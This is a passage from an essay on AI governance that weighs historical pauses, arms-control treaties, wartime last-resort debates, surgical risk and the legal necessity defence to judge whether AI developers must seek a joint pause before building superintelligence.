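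The government could enforce the pause by withholding grants, but it only asked privately funded researchers to join and had no power over those funded by other countries. Even among its own grantees, it was hard to decide which work the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH asked the EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity, whether its coronavirus work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell under the pause. The agency decided that it didn't, on the condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than the original. Critics have attacked that decision ever since.

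Some virologists said that the pause held up work on vaccines and on spotting dangerous strains early. No rival country gained an obvious advantage from it, so the harm was limited to delay. The case supports only the conclusion that a pause can hold for years if one organisation pays for most of the work and wants it to stop. AI development is different because private investors pay for most of it and don't want it to stop.

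### Nuclear talks between rivals

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all the dangerous steps in producing atomic energy, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and the controls set up later.

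In December 1946, ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

No country stopped its nuclear weapons work during the talks. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll a few weeks after Baruch's speech, and its stockpile grew from roughly nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949. It therefore lost almost nothing by trying to negotiate, but its refusal to stop may have made failure more likely, because the plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin, who had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, would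 have accepted any offer. Developers who propose to negotiate while they keep building face the same trade-off.

The world might have avoided the whole nuclear arms race if the plan had succeeded. That shows how valuable success would have been, but trying and failing did almost no harm.

A later attempt did leave one side worse off when it failed. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The pause held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with almost no warning. It carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States was less prepared and at first managed only small underground tests. A government that fears a rival will use a pause to prepare in secret can point to this case. Yet the collapse of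 the pause didn't prevent an agreement. In 1963 the same three countries signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and that a country with nuclear weapons didn't need them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

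The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which at its height employed tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug organisation. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

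Negotiators worked on a system of inspections from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors wouldn't catch cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets.

A leading member of the convention cheated for most of two decades. The convention has still had some value, since nearly every country has joined and no government now admits to having biological weapons. The cheating also did no identifiable military harm to the United States, because the country had given up weapons it didn't much want and kept its nuclear ones. A country that gave up a technology it considered decisive could lose far more from the same deception.

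### Technologies that people held back

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has collected a much longer list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Governments seriously considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The list also includes nuclear-powered aircraft, the American attempt to control the weather over Vietnam, and an early Soviet version of the internet.

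Maas thinks people overlook such cases for understandable reasons. They remember weapons that governments built and treaties that failed better than weapons that were never built. Some decisions to stop probably left no public record. When people do hear of an abandoned technology, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that governments would have raced to build it if it could.

He concedes that this assumption is sometimes right. Governments dropped some projects because they were too expensive or seemed impractical, and others because of bureaucratic infighting. Governments appear to have dropped only a few out of concern about the risks, their reputation or their treaty commitments. He calls the list unfinished and says that many of the cases need closer study. He concludes that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint, but this doesn't mean that restraint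 would be easy or wise for AI.

We couldn't work out how often restraint succeeds from this list, even if it were complete, because Maas looked for technologies that people held back. We would also need to count every serious attempt at restraint that failed, including proposals that governments ignored and nobody now remembers.

The list also mixes easy cases with hard ones. A nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding and did little that an ordinary bomber couldn't, so it was easy to give up. Many of the countries that abandoned nuclear weapons programmes could rely on American protection. These cases don't show that a country has a good chance of giving up a technology that it thinks it needs and that its main rival is building.

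Secrecy distorts the record in both directions because it hides both cheating and technologies that governments dropped. If no senior scientist had defected, historians might now count the Biological Weapons Convention as a clear success. Nobody could have recorded a failure that ended in extinction, so the record would also look reassuring even if such failures were fairly likely.

### What made restraint easier

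The cases mostly support the common view that restraint works when there are few actors, their activity is visible and the technology has little military value, but these conditions don't matter equally.

Having few actors isn't enough to secure an agreement. Only two countries really mattered in 1946, and they failed to agree, whereas the bans on editing embryos have mostly held among thousands of fertility clinics. Low military value seems more important. It helps explain why the biologists could stop in 1974 and why Nixon could give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. But the Soviet government valued those weapons more than the Americans did, so a technology's military value depends partly on who is judging it.

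Countries can sustain limits on a weapon of high military value if each can see whether the others are complying. The 1963 test ban treaty covered the nuclear tests that other countries could readily detect and left out underground ones, because the governments couldn't agree on inspections. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles, and each could monitor the other's defences by satellite. The Soviet Union later broke that treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites spotted it, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Biological weapons are much harder to detect, because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or anthrax.

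Both treaties also required less than a halt. They allowed the two countries to keep building nuclear weapons, and both countries did. A limit that leaves each side with most of what it wants is easier to keep than a ban, but it removes less of the danger.

Advanced AI has few developers at the frontier, and their largest data centres are hard to hide. But its algorithms are easy to hide, and both the American and Chinese governments think AI has great military value. Maas adds that restraint was often easier with past technologies because they took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, or because a single institution controlled them, or because the public disliked them. The first two conditions don't hold for AI, because companies can sell each new model and several of them compete.

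### What governments had agreed on AI by December 2026

The United States and China have started to talk, but neither has agreed to limit its development of AI. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear what kind of incident would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

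In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The 2025 draft treaty would begin with a similar exchange of information.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

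But the agreement may be less substantial than Bessent suggested. It doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and didn't mention limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

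Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord with Trump on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks voluntary commitments like this can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign (*What's In A Name?*, 2026).

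On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies meet these dates. But the accord is between one government and its own companies, and these commitments don't require anyone to slow down.

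Wider talks have produced less. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under a UN weapons convention since 2014. Before a conference in Geneva, a group of government experts agreed on elements of possible rules but did not settle whether they would be binding, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports. The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to keep talking for two more years. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

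At a UN summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to draw up within a year a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* notes that the summit didn't aim at a treaty or binding rules. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes a binding agreement unlikely while he holds that position. One member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but she was not speaking for the government.

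### Whether anyone can still stop

Muhammad Amir, a researcher in security studies, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that rivalry between states is removing the political capacity to pause AI development. He considers the strongest version of the proposal, a coordinated slowdown of the most capable systems once they reach agreed danger thresholds. He says governments increasingly connect AI with their survival, and each would have to slow down without being able to confirm that its rival had done the same. Inspectors can't examine an AI model the way they can examine the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

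He gives two main examples of how control is lost. Within a year of the United States restricting chip exports, the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei's phones. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and it said the weakness that prompted the order could already be reproduced in rival systems.

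These examples don't quite show that the capacity to stop is gone. Export controls are meant to slow a country that hasn't agreed to them, which is harder than checking on one that has. Bessent claims that China is still "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, although he has an obvious motive to say that American policy works. The suspension of Anthropic's models shows that a government can switch off a frontier system within its own borders. The rival took no matching step in either case, and an agreement would have to secure one.

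Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose building an "off switch" before deciding whether to use it. The switch would consist of the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that countries need to halt dangerous AI development together. They argue that even people who don't want a halt now should want one to be possible. Training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which governments could monitor, though Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

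Their proposal requires less trust than an immediate pause, since no country has to give up its position while the monitoring is being set up. Amir's objection still partly applies, because a government that won't let foreigners into its data centres during a pause probably won't let them in beforehand either. But both sides would learn this before either had stopped work.

Amir would give up on the pause and concentrate on rules that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal force and a crisis hotline. A hotline does benefit each side, and the United States and China have agreed to one. Human control fits less clearly, because requiring a person to approve each attack slows decisions down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. The deadlock in Geneva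 also suggests that major military powers see some advantage in keeping their options open. They may still keep humans in control voluntarily, but other countries couldn't count on it.

### What odds the record supports

A single probability of success based on past pauses and agreements depends on which attempts we count and how we define success.

The table shows four ways of estimating the chance of success. The five cases in the first two rows are recombinant DNA, the American funding pause, the 1946 plan, the Biological Weapons Convention and the editing of embryos. Each range has a 90% probability of containing the true chance, assuming that all the attempts in the row had the same chance of success and that every possible value of that chance seemed equally likely before we looked at them.

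| Attempts counted, and what counts as success | Successes | Range for the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The five cases, if those the restraint covered mostly kept to it | 3 of 5 | 27% to 85% |
| The five cases, if the work in question stopped everywhere | 1 of 5 | 6% to 58% |
| Rival governments and military technology: the 1946 plan, the Biological Weapons Convention, the autonomous weapons talks | 0 of 3 | 1% to 53% |
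| The same three, plus the 1963 test ban and the 1972 missile defence treaty | 2 of 5 | 15% to 73% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to an agreement between the United States and China. Together they are consistent with a chance of success anywhere from almost zero to nearly three in four, and every entry is debatable. The testing pause of 1958 held for nearly three years and then collapsed, so it could count as a success or a failure. The autonomous weapons talks haven't finished. Someone who wants a complete halt might leave out the treaties of 1963 and 1972 because they only set limits.

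Even these ranges are too narrow, because the attempts weren't a random sample and didn't all have the same chance of success. A proposal to exchange test results has better odds than a proposal to close data centres, even between the same two governments. The odds also depend on who is in office and what inspectors can detect.

The break-even probability was 25% in the earlier example of a developer that could seek an agreement first. That figure falls inside three of the four ranges and just below the fourth, so the historical cases don't show whether the developer should make an attempt that would leave things worse if it failed. Rivals did agree to limit a technology they both valued in 1963 and 1972, which is enough to justify an offer that would leave things no worse if it failed. For anything more ambitious, a developer or government would learn more by asking whether its rival would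 let inspectors into one data centre than by looking for another historical case.

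## What comparisons with diplomacy, medicine and law can show

Past pauses can't show how likely an agreement is, but other decisions called last resorts can help with different parts of the question. Governments have argued about how long to negotiate before a war, patients decide whether to risk an operation, and courts hear defendants who say they had no choice. Regulators and scientific academies have also written rules for dangerous research that explicitly address alternatives.

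### Sanctions and concessions in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN imposed sanctions within days. In November the US government decided to double its forces in the Gulf, and the Security Council gave Iraq until 15 January to withdraw. The bombing began two days after the deadline. *Just-War Theory after the Gulf War* (2022) reports that a main question for most people in the public debate was whether the war was a last resort.

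Many critics thought that the sanctions on Iraq, only about five months old, needed more time. *The Gulf War and the Criterion of Last Resort* (2024) argues that the decision to double the American forces pre-empted the sanctions before they could take full effect. The theologian Oliver O'Donovan argued, on the other side, that sanctions are themselves a form of indiscriminate war. The deaths that Joy Gordon later attributed to the Iraq sanctions give some support to his objection.

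The critics' point about the troops also applies to technology. Preparing for war made it harder to give the alternative more time, because a government can't easily keep half a million soldiers waiting in a desert. Similarly, a company that borrows heavily to build data centres makes a later pause more expensive. If it then says it can't afford to stop, its own decision to borrow is part of the reason.

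Governments also disagreed about negotiating. Some wanted a deal for Iraq's withdrawal, but Hurka says any deal would clearly have required concessions, for example over disputed islands on the border with Kuwait. The United States and its closest allies opposed concessions, saying there must be "no rewards for aggression". Hurka thinks diplomacy might otherwise have been the better choice, but these governments found it unacceptable because of deterrence, a contributing cause for war.

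This objection mostly doesn't apply to a pause. A rival that is building advanced AI hasn't invaded anyone and is doing the same thing as the developer that wants it to stop. Offering it chips or a share of the benefits in return for a pause would be an ordinary bargain. But if governments reward whoever is closest to a dangerous capability, others have a reason to race there and ask for a reward too. Governments could reduce this incentive by offering the same terms to everyone who joins.

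### Weapons inspections in 2003

In 2003 the main alternative to war with Iraq, UN inspections, was already under way. Inspectors had returned the previous November, and on 7 March their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that they could inspect sites all over the country without notice (Blix 2003, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*). He said that Iraq had destroyed 34 missiles under supervision after experts found that their range was too long, but that it hadn't given the immediate cooperation that the Council required and had handed over few new documents. He expected the remaining work to take months, not weeks or years. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

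A British public inquiry concluded that the invasion of Iraq was not a last resort. Its chairman accepted that a war could have become necessary later, but said that Saddam Hussein posed no immediate danger when the invasion began, that governments could have kept containing Iraq for a while, and that most members of the Security Council wanted inspections to continue (Chilcot, 2016, *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*).

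So a developer claiming that a technology is a last resort has to show why it needs to build the technology this year, even if somebody will eventually have to build it.

The Iraq Inquiry found that the US administration entirely drove the timing of the invasion, and that the British prime minister, Tony Blair, accepted its timetable in January 2003. Blair had offered partnership partly to influence President Bush, much as a careful AI company might stay in the race to influence its rivals. His offer helped persuade Bush to go to the UN in 2002, but it didn't get the inspectors a few more months. Chilcot concluded that Blair had overestimated his influence. A company that relies on the same argument should be able to name a decision that its rivals would change because it stayed in the race.

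The run-up to the Iraq war also provides an example of an offer that might not have been serious. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service advised in February 2002 that the US administration was considering an ultimatum on inspections that might set the bar "so high that Saddam Hussein would be unable to comply". This advice doesn't prove what the administration later intended, but it shows why anyone judging a failed offer has to look at its terms.

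Officials wrongly believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but Chilcot didn't think the error excused the government. He said somebody should have challenged the intelligence. Blair told the inquiry that nobody could have known in advance how difficult the occupation would be. The inquiry disagreed, because people had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife and Al Qaida activity before the invasion. This reasoning is close to the evidence-relative standard, but Chilcot also expected decision-makers to question evidence that suited them.

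Supporters of the war could fairly reply that the inspections depended on troops who couldn't wait indefinitely. Blix himself said that the inspectors' easy access "may well be due to the strong outside pressure". According to a United Nations account of the meeting, some members of the Security Council went further and said that Iraq had disarmed only because of the imminent threat of force.

An AI developer could similarly argue that it has to keep building so that its rivals have a reason to negotiate. But an army can threaten an invasion without starting one, whereas a developer that keeps building brings the danger closer. The developer could apply pressure more safely by stopping training but keeping its staff and chips ready, so that rivals know it can resume if they cheat.

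### Who is in danger, and who gets a second chance

Defenders of both Iraq wars could say that the wars were a response to a wrongdoer. This matters because just war theory gives the deaths of enemy soldiers much less weight than those of civilians. Hurka says that on standard military views, soldiers may kill a hundred or even a thousand enemy soldiers if necessary to save one of their own. Enemy soldiers' deaths are discounted less when a government decides whether to go to war, but popular critics of both wars still concentrated on civilian deaths.

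Suppose a war would save 10,000 people but kill 2,000 civilians and 20,000 enemy soldiers. It would kill more than twice as many people as it saves. But if each soldier's death counts for a tenth as much as a civilian's, the weighted total is 4,000, and the war might be proportionate. A developer can't reduce the total this way, because almost everyone it puts at risk is a bystander.

A developer might reply that a careless rival is liable because it is endangering everyone. If so, other people might be allowed to sabotage the rival's project or impose sanctions on it. But a developer that builds its own dangerous system puts people all over the world at risk, and the rival's recklessness doesn't make those people liable. The developer would still have to justify the risk to them as a lesser evil.

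Negotiating over AI also differs from negotiating with Saddam Hussein, because AI developers share the danger and a joint pause could make all of them safer. Saddam would have lost Kuwait by agreeing to withdraw. An agreement on AI is therefore more promising than the 1991 talks were, at least if all the developers believe in the danger. In 2003 Saddam had to admit inspectors while his opponents didn't, but neither the United States nor China would accept inspections that applied only to itself, and no coalition could force either of them to.

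Another difference is whether a second attempt is possible if the first fails. Suppose talks have a 40% chance of success and war an 80% chance, and the failure of one doesn't change the other's chance. A government that tries talks first and goes to war only if they fail succeeds 88% of the time. A government that fights first and negotiates if the war fails has the same success rate, but many more people die.

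With a technology that could kill everyone, the chance of avoiding catastrophe depends on whether negotiating or building comes first. If building has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and talks have a 40% chance, talking first and building only if the talks fail gives 88%. Building first gives 80%, because after a catastrophe nobody is left to negotiate. Talking first stops being better if failed talks would lower the chance of building safely to below about 67%, perhaps because a careless rival had taken the lead. The comparison with war therefore understates the case for negotiating first, unless failed talks would do a lot of damage.

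### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares superintelligence to surgery on a patient who is already in danger. The patient has advanced coronary artery disease and can expect to live for several more months. He is unlikely to die on any particular day, but the risk adds up. A bypass operation might kill him at once or give him many more years. Whether and when he should have it depends partly on his tolerance for risk and on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

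Bostrom's comparison to a dying patient is a good answer to anyone who assumes that waiting is safe. But the patient has months to live, whereas his models assume that people have 40 more years on average without superintelligence. A condition that will probably kill someone in 40 years leaves much more time to look for a safer treatment.

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery that usually grows slowly but can kill if it bursts. Surgeons can repair it, but the operation is dangerous too. In the 1990s the UK Small Aneurysm Trial randomly assigned 1,090 patients with small aneurysms either to early surgery or to regular scans, with surgery if the aneurysm grew beyond 5.5 centimetres. Nearly 6% of the early-surgery patients died within a month of the operation. After six years, survival was about the same in both groups.

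The trial shows that a patient with a potentially fatal condition isn't always better off having surgery now. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who recommends waiting in many of his own scenarios and expects a successful launch to add far more years of life than any operation. Waiting worked in the trial because the doctors had decided in advance what would make them operate and could detect it with a scan, whereas AI developers have no test as reliable.

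Launching a superintelligence also has no known success rate, because nobody has ever done it. Surgeons have performed heart bypass operations millions of times, so they can tell a patient roughly how often people in his condition die from one. A closer comparison is the first human heart transplant, in 1967. The surgeon, Christiaan Barnard, reportedly told the patient's family that it had an 80% chance of success, but the patient died 18 days later.

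Surgeons performed about a hundred more heart transplants in 1968, but most of the patients soon died and most hospitals stopped. A few teams carried on, notably at Stanford, and many others resumed in the 1980s with a better drug against rejection. Surgeons could learn both from pausing and from continuing because each failure killed one patient and left others who might benefit from the lesson, whereas if the first superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

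Bostrom deals with the unknown risk by adding safety tests to one of his models. The developers begin by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, so their average estimate is 50%. The chance of failing each test equals the true risk. If safety doesn't improve between tests, one pass lowers the average estimate to about 20%, and three passes in a row lower it to about 9%. Bostrom acknowledges that such tests usually can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, a difference that a heart patient would want to know about.

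A patient can also refuse surgery. In an online comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic said that Bostrom's analogy leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it means that a favourable result doesn't authorise anyone to operate.

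Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which is far more than any AI developer has obtained. This standard is much weaker than medical consent, since a majority can't authorise an operation on a patient who refuses it. It is closer to the way democracies approve risks that people can't refuse individually, such as those from a nuclear power station.

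Doctors can treat an unconscious patient without consent if waiting would be dangerous. A developer claiming a similar emergency would have a weaker case, because most people can answer a question about superintelligence, and governments have years to ask it.

Surgery also lets people choose differently. If a thousand heart patients each accept a 20% risk of death, about 200 die and 800 recover, and anyone who dislikes the odds can decline. A launch with a 20% risk of killing everyone imposes the same outcome on them all. An 80-year-old who wants to hurry can't take the risk without also imposing it on a 20-year-old who would rather wait. The expected number of deaths may be the same, but separate operations leave survivors to look after children, keep institutions going and try again.

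### When the law accepts necessity

A person who puts others at risk without their consent may have to defend that choice in court. The criminal defence of necessity covers some people who break the law to avoid something worse, and Uniacke illustrates its requirements with a driver whose licence has expired. The driver may have a defence if she is taking a badly injured passenger to hospital, but not if she is late for work and can't find a taxi. She also has no defence if a competent driver with a valid licence was available to take the passenger instead.

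In another version, the driver has called an ambulance but it hasn't arrived, and she has to judge how long to wait given the danger to the passenger. A developer waiting for an agreement has to make a similar judgment. The fact that an agreement might eventually come doesn't settle how long the developer should wait, but a developer that hasn't asked for one is like a driver who never called the ambulance.

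In all these versions the driver would do very little harm, so her choice depends almost entirely on the alternatives. Suppose instead that the only road to the hospital ran through a crowded market and she would probably hit several people. Driving might still be the only way to save the passenger, but it would no longer be the lesser evil.

The judges reached a similar conclusion in *Dudley and Stephens*. In 1884 four crew members from a sunken English yacht were adrift in a small boat with almost no food or water. After about three weeks Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was 17 and very ill, and the three survivors ate his body. A ship rescued them four days later. Although the jury accepted that the men would probably have died otherwise, the judges convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder. The government reduced their death sentences to six months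 in prison.

The chief justice, Lord Coleridge, had two further objections that apply to developers. He noted that a ship might have picked the men up the next day, so they couldn't have known the killing was necessary. He also warned that the defence "leaves to him who is to profit by it to determine the necessity". A company that expects to earn billions from a technology is in the same position when it decides for itself that it has no alternative.

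Dudley and Stephens meant to kill the boy, whereas a developer doesn't mean to cause a catastrophe. That makes the developer's act less bad, but the developer must still look for alternatives. Uniacke gives the example of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many philosophers think diverting the trolley is permissible because the one death would be a side effect. But the person at the switch can't use that argument if she could pull an emergency brake instead.

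In 2000, the English Court of Appeal allowed a deliberate act that would kill someone, the surgical separation of conjoined twins whose parents had refused consent. The weaker twin depended on her sister's heart and lungs, and doctors expected both girls to die within months if they stayed joined. Separating them would kill the weaker twin immediately but probably save the other. One of the judges, Lord Justice Brooke, relied on necessity. He required that the act be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, that the doctors do no more than was reasonably necessary, and that the harm caused not be disproportionate to the harm avoided.

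This case is closer than an ordinary bypass to what Bostrom describes, because both twins would have died if the doctors had done nothing. But the doctors had good evidence that the deaths would come soon, and they had to persuade a court before they operated. A developer that says everyone will die without superintelligence is talking about deaths spread over many decades, and its project might not prevent most of them.

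The law doesn't always allow people to argue that they chose the lesser evil. In *The Laws of War and the "Lesser Evil"*, Blum points out that the laws of war reject this defence completely. Defenders of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki say the attacks ended the war sooner and saved lives, but deliberately killing civilians is a war crime even if that is true. Blum discusses several reasons for such a strict rule, including uncertainty about the results and the fear that one exception would lead to others. She finds that none of them justifies excluding the defence altogether.

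Blum would allow the defence under narrow conditions. The act must aim to reduce harm to people other than the defendant's compatriots, the defendant must reasonably expect it to do so directly, and any alternative with a similar humanitarian result must be at least as harmful. A developer that wanted to protect its own country's lead would have trouble meeting the first condition. One that hoped to make the world safer by influencing its rivals would have trouble meeting the second, because its project would reduce the danger only if other people responded as it hoped.

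Courts usually consider necessity after the act, as they did with Dudley and Stephens. That would be too late for a technology that might kill everyone. The twins' doctors had to get permission first, and the rules for dangerous research also require permission in advance.

### Two rules for dangerous research

When the US health department ended its pause on funding certain pathogen experiments in December 2017, it published eight criteria for deciding which to fund. One requires that there be "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" with less risk. Another requires that the potential benefits justify the potential risks. Necessity and proportionality are therefore separate conditions in the framework, as Uniacke recommends.

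People other than the researchers judged whether a project met these criteria. The agency considering whether to fund the project referred it to a departmental group with expertise in areas such as biosafety, ethics and law. The group gave advice and the agency made the final decision. The group reviewed only three projects in the first five years, so the framework's effect depended heavily on which projects the agency referred. The framework didn't cover privately funded research.

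The words "equally efficacious" make the criterion weaker than it first appears. Suppose an experiment on a dangerous virus has a 90% chance of answering a question, and a test on a harmless relative has an 85% chance. Read literally, the criterion permits the dangerous experiment because the safer one is slightly less likely to answer the question. Lazar's objection to definitions like this applies here, since a gain of five percentage points may not be worth the extra risk. A better criterion would require the improvement to justify the added danger.

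The phrase "the same question" can also make the search for alternatives too narrow. If researchers ask which mutations would let a particular flu virus spread through the air between mammals, they may have to create such a virus to find out. If they ask how to prepare for a flu pandemic, they could also monitor farms or develop vaccines that work against many strains. So the reviewers have to ask why the narrower question matters, just as Oberman asks why a state cares about each part of its war aim.

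In May 2024 the US government published a broader policy that was to replace the 2017 framework a year later. The day before it was due to take effect, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, a deadline they missed. He also told them to suspend federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until they had finished, so a pause replaced case-by-case review in the meantime.

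The other rule comes from a 2017 report on human genome editing by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. It would allow clinical trials of heritable editing, which changes the DNA that a child passes on, only under strict conditions, the first of which is "the absence of reasonable alternatives". The report acknowledged that this phrase was vague and that different societies would interpret it differently.

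The academies can only give advice, and in the United States nobody can currently approve such a trial. The Food and Drug Administration would normally decide, but since 2015 Congress has barred it from considering applications that involve heritable changes to embryos.

In 2020 an international commission organised by the US academies and Britain's Royal Society made the condition much more precise. It would limit the first uses of heritable editing to prospective parents who have no other options, or only very poor ones, for having a genetically related child without a serious single-gene disease. If both parents have sickle cell disease, for example, all their embryos will normally have it too. If both are only carriers, about three-quarters of their embryos will be free of it, so they can use embryo screening instead.

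The commission defined very poor options as an expected share of unaffected embryos of 25% or less. These couples would first have to go through at least one unsuccessful cycle of embryo screening. This makes the rule a try-first rule for people whose alternative has a small but real chance of working, and a comparative rule for people who have no such chance. A failed cycle is expensive, takes months and can be hard on the woman, but the couple can still consider editing afterwards. The commission therefore requires an attempt where failure does little to worsen the later choice.

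Like the pathogen rule, the commission's condition depends on how people describe the aim. Here the aim is a genetically related child, so adoption and donated eggs or sperm do not count as alternatives. Many parents care deeply about having a genetic link, but someone who thought it mattered less would say that almost no couple needs heritable editing. Even with these conditions, the organisers of an international summit in 2023 said that such editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

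These rules are the closest models for a risky technology because they don't depend on anyone being an aggressor. They protect bystanders and future children, who can't consent. They require people to consider alternatives before the work begins, and they give the decision to someone other than those who want to do the work. A developer of advanced AI could meet a similar standard by explaining its aim to an outside body, listing the safer methods it had considered and providing its evidence that they wouldn't be good enough. The body would need the power to refuse permission.

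Neither rule deals with rivals. Reviewers under the 2017 framework didn't have to ask whether a foreign laboratory would do the same experiment less safely, and the genome editing conditions make no exception for a clinic that fears another clinic will go first. This is reasonable in those fields, because waiting rarely makes everyone else less safe. It also avoids a loophole, since almost any applicant could claim that somebody else would do the work anyway.

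Someone reviewing AI projects would have to consider rivals, because one developer's pause might give the lead to a more dangerous one. The reviewer could ask a developer that relied on this argument to name the rival and show that the rival was close behind and that its own project would reduce the total danger. The developer should also have to show what joint pause it had offered and how the rival had answered. Even then, a national reviewer could only refuse permission to the developer applying for it, and would need an agreement with other governments to stop the rival as well.
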